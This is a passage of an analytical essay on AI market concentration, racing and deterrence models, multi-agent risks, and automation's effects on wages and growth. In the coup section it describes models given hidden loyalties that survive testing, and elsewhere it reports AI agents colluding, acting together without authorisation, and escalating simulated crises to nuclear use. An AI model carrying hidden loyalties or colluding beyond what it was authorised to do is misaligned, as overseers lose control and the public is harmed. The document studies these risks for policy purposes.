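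American export controls explain part of the difference in chips between the United States and China. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also cover many products made abroad with American technology, so they apply to manufacturers such as TSMC. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

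These controls also encourage Chinese buyers to support domestic suppliers. After tighter rules interrupted Nvidia's official exports in 2025, Huawei became the largest source of AI computing power in China, measured by its chips' rated speed. Huawei supplied only about 3% of the world's new AI compute in the last quarter of 2025. By April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to export a more advanced chip, the H200, to China.

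A government's authority over its own developers is harder to measure. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets an American president require companies to fill government orders before others, but in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Chinese developers must register many public AI services with the internet regulator, and a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. The European Union can fine the developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, even if they are based elsewhere.

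The US government has by far the most potential control, because the five largest chip owners and the five developers with the most compute are all American. It has not directed these companies as one project. If it did, Hanson would presumably count them as a single actor, however many models they released.

### Groups that depend on open-weight models

Universities, small companies and most governments can't afford to train a leading model. If a model's weights are open, they can adapt their own copy and run it on any suitable computer, so they don't have to depend on the developer of a closed model. Network World reports that countries including Denmark want to move some of their computing away from American providers, and open-weight models make it easier to move AI work.

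This independence applies only to the model they already have, since its developer may stop publishing weights. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so some groups would depend on Chinese companies instead of American ones. They also still need chips, and would have to bid against OpenAI and Anthropic for them. If rents rose to the level Patel describes, a free model could become too expensive for many of its users to run.

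### How divided control could collapse

Companies could merge, which raises the HHI by 2ab when their shares are a and b. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise the developers' index from about 2,200 to 3,300, and US agencies presume that far smaller increases harm competition in a market this concentrated. The agencies could still approve such a merger on national security grounds. Developers might also combine voluntarily. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

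A government could nationalise developers or their chips. If the United States took over the compute of the five largest owners, the ownership index would rise from about 1,240 to more than 5,000, even if the chips stayed where they were. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because it would not leave superintelligence to start-ups. Others expect companies to keep their owners while officials oversee their security, research and customers. This oversight could concentrate decisions almost as much as nationalisation, and outsiders might find it hard to tell when it had happened.

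Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a third route in the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing a state has always needed help from many people, such as soldiers who obey orders and officials who keep the government running. Their ability to refuse is an important protection. If AI systems can do this work, a few people might no longer need the help of soldiers and officials.

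Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to the head of state instead of to the law. A senior person at a developer could give models a secret loyalty that survives testing, and those models could help build later ones and pass the loyalty on. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons development, persuasion and strategy. This third route is most likely after a software intelligence explosion.

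They recommend training AI systems to refuse to assist coups, testing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful capabilities. They also want several groups to share control of military systems so that no one person can command all of those systems.

The argument holds only if AI controls, or can acquire, enough physical force for a coup. Armies still consist mainly of people, so a coup of this kind would be difficult today even with a much better model. But the number of developers is a poor measure of how widely control is spread. Ten competing developers would offer little protection if an army bought all its systems from one of them, or if one official controlled the systems from all ten. Competition helps most when rivals can inspect each other's models and different parts of the state use different ones.

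### December 2026, layer by layer

No single description fits every layer.

| Layer | Best description | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking | A chain of near-monopolies | ASML, TSMC and Chinese refiners each control a different stage |
| Chip ownership | An American oligopoly | Five companies own about 71% of compute |
| Frontier development | An oligopoly, and a two-state contest by country | A few American companies lead and Chinese developers follow |
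| Deployment | Multipolar | Many firms can choose among closed models or run open ones |
| Legal authority | A two-state contest, with other states holding vetoes | Washington and Beijing govern most leading developers, but not ASML or TSMC |

The supply of advanced AI is best described as an oligopoly. The world is still multipolar in Hanson's weaker sense, because no one actor dominates making or using advanced AI. This is much more because control is divided among a handful of suppliers and two governments than because there are thousands of independent users. Relatively few decisions could end this multipolarity. The compute figures deserve the closest attention over the next two years, since OpenAI and Anthropic could come to use most of the world's supply without a merger, a new law or a coup.

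## Racing, conflict and cooperation among many actors

Even if no single actor dominates AI, the actors who share control of it may cut precautions to keep up with one another, attack one another's projects, or deploy AI agents that interact in harmful ways.

### Racing at the expense of safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

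A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, e is 1 and μ is 2. The stronger team has a capability of 1.2 and the weaker one 0.8. The result depends on what they know:

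- **Neither team knows any capabilities, including its own.** Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/2. It also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/2. The gain is never larger than the cost, so both teams choose full safety.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Each sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%.
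- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The weaker team is willing to drop all precautions, because it has nothing to lose. The stronger team can stay ahead only by cutting its safety to 0.4, the gap between them. The chance of disaster is 60%.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average risks of disaster over all possible capabilities, with μ still at 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
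|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

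Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. Merging would reduce the risk of a race by moving the world closer to a unipolar outcome.

The model fits Hanson's scenario only loosely, because the model has one finish line and one winner. If AI advances in small steps that followers can copy, a team loses less by coming second, which is equivalent to a lower e. But there are also many more races, and a 1% risk of disaster at each of 50 steps amounts to a 39% risk overall.

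### Trust between rivals

*Racing to Ruin*, the paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) behind Clark's newsletter item on trust and transparency, examines when two competing firms would stop in time to avoid a disaster. In the model, each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end the profits of both.

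If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, neither will go beyond the point where the proportional gain in profit from further progress no longer exceeds the rate of disaster. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too.

In practice, a firm may take time to find out that its rival has stopped. Suppose the disaster rate is constant at λ, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and firms discount the future at rate r. Racing forever is then a possible equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

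(λ − α + β) / (r × α)

Fudenberg and Koh's example uses λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1. If time is measured in years, the limit is 15 years, so rational firms that trust each other don't need especially good monitoring.

Trust makes a much larger difference. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With an average delay of two years, the same example gives these results:

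- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, both always race until disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, rational firms might stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 17%, stopping first can be worthwhile. At 50%, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4%.

These thresholds are low because the assumed chance of disaster is so high, at 63% in the first year of racing. They illustrate the mechanism and aren't estimates for real companies.

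As monitoring improves, a race can also become harder to stop before it becomes easier. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If a firm needs three years to confirm that its rival has stopped, the two can still agree to stop together. If it needs one year, each would rather keep racing until it has that confirmation, so neither stops. If it needs less than about six months, being the first to stop becomes worthwhile.

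All this assumes that the danger ends when both firms stop. If existing systems remain dangerous even after they stop, only the added risk from further progress restrains the firms. A uniformly higher level of danger then prolongs the race, because the firms have less to lose.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen whenever the leading firm is ahead of it. Suppose each firm's profits would grow by 25% a year if both raced, and safety research advances at 60% of the firms' top speed. Slowing to match safety research costs each firm 10 percentage points of annual profit growth, so both are better off slowing down if racing carries an effective disaster rate above 10% a year. At intermediate levels of risk, however, both may race because each expects the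 other to.

In this model, hiding new capabilities until release makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that knowing more about capabilities increases risk. The results differ because a team in a single race has more reason to cut corners when it sees that a rival is close, whereas firms in a continuing relationship can punish a rival when they see that it has sped up. The continuing relationship seems closer to the AI industry of 2026, in which the same few companies release new models every few months.

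Those companies have at least said they want to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). In September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development, all within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Huamani and Chan, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), describe competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to slowing down.

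Statements like these should raise trust a little, but a company that never intended to stop could make them too. Actions that require a sacrifice and that rivals can check would be better evidence. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. Staying private may be a sacrifice, but it doesn't show rivals how fast OpenAI is training new models.

### Deterrence by sabotage

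States can threaten each other in ways that companies can't. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Sabotage could start with cyberattacks or the corruption of a model during training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes more extreme cases, in which a state might destroy data centres or parts of the chip supply chain. States that expect such attacks might avoid the most provocative kinds of AI development. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, because MAIM relies on attacking before a rival finishes rather than retaliating after an attack.

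Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat of sabotage is credible. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that frontier development relies on a few enormous data centres and fragile supply chains, and that its security is weak. They also argue that sabotage can delay a project and signal resolve even if it doesn't stop the project.

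A second problem is knowing when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials for this reason. Watching many laboratories is also harder than watching one. The spies could also steal the technology and speed up the race.

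False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival makes a bid for dominance in 2% of years, and intelligence agencies detect 90% of these bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of other years. About 16% of alarms would then be real, and a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking an ordinary project.

The objection from Mazarr that matters most for Hanson's scenario is that if superintelligence emerges through "a thousand incremental steps", no single step clearly justifies a war. Hendrycks and Khoja still propose a threshold for an attack, the point where a large number of AIs design the next generation without human help. They add that deterrence can work with vague limits, since nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on the United States would lead to nuclear retaliation.

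Vague limits may be enough to deter an obvious attack on a power grid, but they are less useful when the prohibited activity grows out of normal business. OpenAI's agents already complete almost half of certain research tasks unaided, and a foreign government would struggle to tell when they could complete all of them. Mazarr's objection therefore seems right if progress is steady, but the case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is stronger if automated research leads to a sudden acceleration.

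*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a threat can deter governments only if they believe it, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make any deterrence regime temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja accept many of the dangers but attribute them to the race itself. They see MAIM as a way to use inspections and agreed steps of escalation to manage an impulse to sabotage that states would have anyway.

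The main alternative is to make an attack less tempting. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also keep watching each other and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. Most importantly, they would disperse and protect their systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

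When one state is ahead, its promises of restraint are hard to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers technical limits that a leading state could build into its systems. A ban on first strikes would require a system to determine who attacked first, and a state might learn to trick it. A geographical limit would only require the system to determine its own location. Even with such limits in place, the leading state could build new systems without them.

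So far, the US and China have tried to reassure each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work. The incident channel could still reduce false alarms, which are among the worst dangers of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

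### When AI agents interact

Companies and states increasingly act through AI agents, and agents that are safe individually can still produce a bad result together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides such failures into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when agents want the same result but choose incompatible actions. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else, such as customers.

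Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with language models acting as drivers. They trained two models in different driving conventions, each suited to its own roads, then had them make way for an emergency vehicle on a shared road. The specialised models failed 77.5% of the time, compared with 5% for unspecialised models.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models play the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises, exchanging signals and choosing actions turn by turn. When Claude played against itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 6 but lasted 40 turns. Both pairs had a record of making credible threats, which should produce caution according to many theories of deterrence. Two pairings in an artificial game are weak evidence of how often real systems would escalate,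 but they are a reason not to assume that credible threats between AI systems will keep the peace.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to collude, but they typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents based on language models also set prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above it they went.

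Unwanted cooperation has also happened outside such experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents acted together without authorisation, and Clark expects more incidents like this.

### Institutions for many holders

Market economies already have institutions for managing many powerful, self-interested actors. Contract law lets them rely on one another without a common boss, if a court can identify the person or firm behind each agent. Liability law makes them pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to take care.

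Liability works badly for very large harms, because a firm can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company's expected loss is only $5 million. The company therefore has no financial reason to spend $20 million to remove the risk, although society would gain if it did.

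Compulsory insurance can correct this. An insurer covering the full $100 billion would charge at least $100 million, and would presumably offer a discount to a company that took precautions. But insurers need data to set such prices, and might go bankrupt in a catastrophe. Insurance also can't compensate anyone for a disaster that kills everyone. To address this, Hanson's *Foom Liability*, a 2023 blog post, proposes extra damages for smaller accidents that have features of a larger one, such as an AI deceiving its owners or resisting their control.

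Competition policy can keep enough suppliers in the market for customers to have a choice. But laws against price-fixing usually require some kind of agreement, and there was none between the pricing programs described above. The same laws could discourage rival developers from agreeing to slow down, since an agreement to delay better products looks a lot like a cartel. Governments would probably need to exempt narrow safety agreements and supervise them closely.

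Hanson has proposed removing policies that favour large technology firms, to prevent excessive concentration without breaking up companies. Regulation with high fixed costs is one plausible candidate for removal. A rule that costs every developer $20 million a year takes 0.2% of a company's revenue if it brings in $10 billion a year, but 20% if it brings in $100 million. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who similarly warn that government action to slow AI could protect established companies.

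This proposal would help only to the extent that policy causes concentration. Removing such rules wouldn't make frontier training runs cheaper, and some of the rules may prevent accidents. Reducing fixed costs for less dangerous models would be a more cautious way to achieve the same aim.

For markets in which AI agents trade with one another, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards, intended to work even if general intelligence emerges from a patchwork of agents:

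- **Market design** sets the rules and incentives for agents' transactions. It also keeps the market separate from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents get outside data through approved channels, and people check important outputs before they take effect.
- **Agent safety** requires each agent to meet a basic standard before it can take part, so that one badly made agent is less likely to harm the rest.
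- **Monitoring and oversight** look for dangerous patterns across the whole market, including collusion that tests of single agents would miss.
- **Regulation** assigns responsibility when many agents contribute to the same harm, and gives outside authorities the power to intervene.

The four layers of safeguards work best if they fail for different reasons. If each independently misses 10% of dangerous events, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. But if the agents, monitors and inspectors all use copies of one model, and a shared flaw makes them all miss the same 1% of dangerous events, at least 100 times as many will get through.

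The strict separation in the market-design layer is also expensive. Businesses want agents because they can make payments and deal with the outside world, so a company that skips the human checks will operate faster and at lower cost than one that performs them. Unless regulators enforce the rules on everyone, competition will weaken the safeguards much as it weakens safety in the race models.

### Many holders or one

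A single holder of advanced AI would have no one to race and could enforce rules everywhere, but no other actor would be able to stop it.

| Danger | With many holders | With one holder |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Rivals cut precautions to keep up | No competitor or outsider may catch a mistake |
| Misuse | More people have access to dangerous abilities | Fewer people have access, but each has more power |
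| War | Rivals may fight repeated crises | Others may attack to prevent the takeover |
| Bad values | People can resist or switch to another holder | One set of values may become permanent |

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that invites project proposals to the non-profit Foresight Institute, argues that people have studied the risks of a multipolar world much more than those of central control. It accepts that a multipolar world could suffer from the spread of weapons, attempted takeovers and failures to coordinate, but argues that central control attracts ruthless people, creates a single target for attackers, and leaves fewer independent testers to notice a deceptive AI.

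Its argument about war is especially good. The world already has several nuclear powers, so a unipolar future would have to emerge from a multipolar world. If one project seems close to taking control, its rivals have a reason to attack before it succeeds. Comparing an established, peaceful world government with today's rivalry leaves out the risk of war during the transition.

The essay also proposes ways to make a multipolar world safer. Personal AIs could find and negotiate agreements that are now too much trouble to arrange. Programs that can read each other's code could verify how each will behave, and so cooperate when doing so would otherwise be too risky. This would address the lack of trust in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it suits ordinary programs better than neural networks, whose behavior is hard to predict from their weights. The essay concludes that multipolar futures deserve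 more attention, but it doesn't claim to show that they are safer, and it leaves open whether competition might gradually reduce human influence even if nothing else goes wrong.

Bostrom argues against wide access in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from simple materials, and a few people among billions would use one.

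The argument depends on numbers. If each of N people with access has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe in a year, then

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing the software, the chance that at least one does is 0.1% for 1,000 people and 63% for a million. Making the average user more trustworthy lowers this chance, but growth in the number of users may outweigh the improvement.

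Bostrom's possible remedies are much stronger global governance and preventive policing, which in the extreme case means watching everyone all the time. He acknowledges that such a system could support a permanent tyranny. The most obvious objection to his argument is therefore that avoiding one catastrophe might require creating the conditions for another.

Another reply is that wide access also helps defenders. Thousands of independent users can find flaws that a developer's own testers miss, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* recommends paying people to find them with AI. This works well when a defender can repair a flaw quickly, but less well against biological weapons, since a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software update.

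The arguments against wide access also don't imply that only one developer should hold frontier models, since ten developers could each control one and all refuse to help anyone make a pathogen. But the level of protection depends on the least careful developer. If each has an independent 5% chance per year of releasing or losing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one will do so in a given year is about 40%.

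Developers can reduce that chance by testing what an open-weight model could do if misused. According to Clark, the start-up Thinking Machines did this before releasing its model Inkling. It trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open-weight models already gave. The company is also considering filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data and releasing models in stages, with the weights last. The test is sensible for one release, but if developers compare each model only with those already available, the overall danger could rise a little with every release. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent that, if developers in every country accepted it.

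## Work, wages and growth during the transition

In Hanson's scenario, most people would notice the transition at work long before they noticed which AI developer was ahead. Software takes over a few tasks at a time, so most jobs would be partly automated for years. Whether people earn more or less during those years depends mainly on how much output rises compared with the share of the work they lose.

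### Partial automation and the average wage

Suppose an insurance claims handler spends half the day on paperwork and half talking to customers. If software takes over the paperwork, the handler can settle twice as many claims, and each hour with customers becomes more valuable to the insurer. But the insurer then needs only half as many handlers for the same number of claims. It will hire more only if cheaper claims handling more than doubles its business. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, adds that the workers most at risk may be those competing against colleagues who use AI well.

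Economists extend this reasoning to the whole economy with a task model, in which output comes from a large number of tasks that either people or machines can do. In the simplest version, customers spend a fixed fraction of their income on each task, whatever it costs. If every task has the same weight, labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people still do:

average wage = output per worker × share of tasks done by people

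Suppose output per worker is $120,000. If people do half the tasks and receive half the output, the average wage is $60,000. If machines then take over half of the remaining human tasks, labour's share falls to 25%, and the average wage rises only if output per worker passes $240,000. Growth to $180,000 would cut the average wage to $45,000 even though output per worker is 50% higher, while growth to $300,000 would raise it to $75,000.

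The speed of the change matters too. Output per worker has to grow by 3.5% a year to double in 20 years, and by almost 15% a year to double in five. In advanced economies, it has grown by about 2% a year over the past century.

### Hanson's growth model

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which dates from 2001, builds both effects of automation into a standard model of economic growth:

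Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If labour's exponent, α, is 0.25, 10% more labour raises output by about 2.4%.

Labour is the sum of human work, H, and work by machines intelligent enough to replace people, U. Ordinary computers make human workers more productive, while the machines in U compete with them. At first those machines cost too much for anyone to buy, so U is zero and

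wage = α × Y / H

Wages then rise in step with output per person, as they have in the past. Once computers are cheap enough, investors start buying machines to do human jobs, and competition ties the wage to the cost of a machine. If P is the price of the machine, its owner has to earn back the interest on P and the value the machine loses as newer ones get cheaper:

wage = P × (interest rate + rate at which P falls)

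If a machine worker costs $100,000, interest is 10% and computer prices halve every two years, the machine has to earn about $45,000 a year. A person doing the same job can't charge more than that. Two years later the machine costs $50,000, and the wage is about $22,000. Wages now fall as fast as computer prices, even though the economy is growing faster than ever.

The model's growth rate, when growth is steady, is

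growth of Y = (growth of A + α × growth of H + γ × rate at which P falls) / (1 − β − γ)

When machines can do every human job, labour's exponent in the production function applies to computers instead of people. Hanson illustrated this with β at 0.5, population growing by 1.5% a year, general technology improving by 1% a year, and computer prices halving every two years.

| | Before machine intelligence | After |
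|---|---|---|
| Exponent for human labour, α | 0.25 | 0 |
| Exponent for computers, γ | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Top of the fraction | 2.07% | 10.36% |
| Bottom of the fraction | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth of output per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months |

Growth becomes ten times as fast for two reasons. Computers improve much faster than other technology and now matter far more to the economy, which makes the numerator of the growth-rate formula five times as large. The economy can also produce workers as fast as it can pay for them, which roughly halves the denominator.

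The result depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, growth after the transition would be about 25% a year. The result also depends on whether customers insist on human service in some jobs, perhaps for status. If this kept α at 0.05 instead of zero, output would double every 27 months, and wages would again rise with output.

A second version of the model suits steady accumulation better, because in it machines take over one type of job after another. People keep the jobs where their advantage over computers is greatest, and the wage depends on the size of that advantage in the job machines are about to take. Wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices if human advantage has a limit, but they can keep rising if some jobs favour people by an ever larger factor.

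The change could still be quick. Hanson supposed that people's advantage over machines is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the scale as in the job a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three-quarters in four years. Output per person more than doubles in that time, but people's share of the jobs falls by two-thirds, so the wage drops by a fifth or a quarter.

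These calculations assume that firms can build machines instantly and that capital never wears out, and both assumptions make growth look easier than it is. The paper also mentions that Hanson had earlier used historical growth rates to project when the world economy would start doubling every year or two, with a median date of around 2025. That hasn't happened, but the missed date is weak evidence against the wage mechanism, which doesn't depend on when machines become cheap enough.

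### Bottleneck tasks

When some tasks become very productive, those that don't improve take up a growing share of costs and limit total output. Economists call this the Baumol effect. A hospital with free and unlimited diagnosis, for example, would still need people to lift patients if robots couldn't. The more diagnoses it made, the more a shortage of these workers would hold it back.

How tight the limit is depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks instead of between researchers and compute. Hanson's equation sets it at 1, where extra machines can always make up for a shortage of people. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, assume a value below 1. In their model, if machines were unlimited and free, output per worker could reach at most

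(1 / share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1 − σ))

times its level without automation. This supposes that everyone who loses a task moves to one of the remaining tasks. If nobody moves, the exponent is σ/(1 − σ) instead.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0, workers move | σ = 0, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.5, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | no gain | 4 times | 2 times |
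| 80% | 5 times | no gain | 25 times | 5 times |

Retraining therefore matters for growth as well as for displaced workers. When machines do 80% of tasks and σ = 0.5, moving those workers into the remaining tasks makes the ceiling five times as high.

Bottlenecks slow growth but raise the wages of people who work in them. As machines become plentiful, each extra one adds little, and most of the income goes to whoever does the scarce tasks. Labour's share of income can then be much larger than its share of tasks, so the simple task model may underestimate wages as long as people still do some of the necessary work.

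### Three models of the path to full automation

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them, and assume that machines can handle more complex tasks each year. Capital has to spread over a growing number of automated tasks, while workers crowd into the rest. Once each remaining task has as much labour as each automated task has capital, labour is no longer the scarcer of the two, and wages collapse to what an equivalent amount of capital earns. This happens when

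share of tasks automated = K / (K + L)

The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour and 61% of tasks already automated. If capital stayed at that level, wages would collapse when automation reached 82% of tasks. Investment raises that threshold, so wages depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation.

"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" simulates four versions of the race between automation and capital accumulation. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, output and wages both grow by about 2% a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth settles at 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three years. In the fourth version, a burst of automation covers many tasks but leaves a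 long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up.

Their long-run formulas also show that faster automation raises wage growth up to a point and then lowers it. With the same parameters, wages grow by 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks annually, and by 18% if they take over 9%. Wage growth falls to 6% when the automation rate is 15%, and stops when it is above 18%. These figures are far too high to use as forecasts, but the pattern gives a reason to care about the pace of automation even if machines will eventually do every task.

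This result is fragile, however. If a fixed resource such as land or minerals receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The fixed resource limits growth, and investment can't keep up with automation.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers a later economy where AI can do all work and compute keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts, which the economy can grow without. In his model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, because using compute on it would be a waste.

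Wages in this economy can't exceed the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. If $30,000 of compute a year could do an accountant's job, no employer would pay an accountant more than that. This ceiling stays fixed while output grows with the supply of compute, so labour's share of income tends towards zero, although wages need not fall towards zero themselves.

Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Korinek and Suh describe a collapse in wages, but they start from a different economy. Restrepo's original economy has only labour. In Korinek and Suh's, workers already benefit from a large stock of machines that are useless without them, and they lose that advantage once the machines can run on their own. Today's workers are in the second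 position, so Restrepo's guarantee is less reassuring for them. He accepts that it can fail if people and AI compete for other scarce resources.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the links between AI and the economy in more detail. Investment pays for chips and research, more compute automates more tasks, and the extra output funds further investment. In the model, economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year.

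Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI can do just 30% of tasks. For growth above 30%, AI must be able to do 50% to 70% of tasks. When they added investor uncertainty, research benefits that developers can't capture, and displaced workers who never find other tasks all at once, growth was still 12% a year at 40% automation, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their 20th-century peak.

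Potlogea and Ho were surprised at how little the bottlenecks slowed growth, but the model's other results are a reason for caution. With its default settings, it predicts that the world would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when a $500 billion project counted as enormous, and that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The model also assumes that software can replace labour without robots or other equipment. But it leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would add to growth.

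| Model | Main assumption | Wages | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Computer prices keep falling quickly | Rise, then fall with computer prices | 4.3% a year, then 45% |
| Korinek and Suh | Automation races against investment | Rise if some tasks always remain and automation is slow enough | 2% to 18% a year |
| Restrepo | AI can do all work and compute grows without limit | Cannot exceed the cost of replacement compute | Follows the growth of compute |
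| Epoch AI | Investment in compute automates more and more tasks | Not the model's focus | 2 to 20 times the recent average |

Whether the transition feels gradual depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if compute is scarce, firms automate each task once enough compute is available, and wages adjust smoothly. If software is the obstacle, firms automate a task as soon as a program can do it, and the pay of people with that skill can drop suddenly. Steady accumulation of software is closer to the second case, so an advance that has little effect on the economy as a whole may still severely hurt a few thousand people.

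### What the employment data show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It uses monthly records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compares employment across the groups since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

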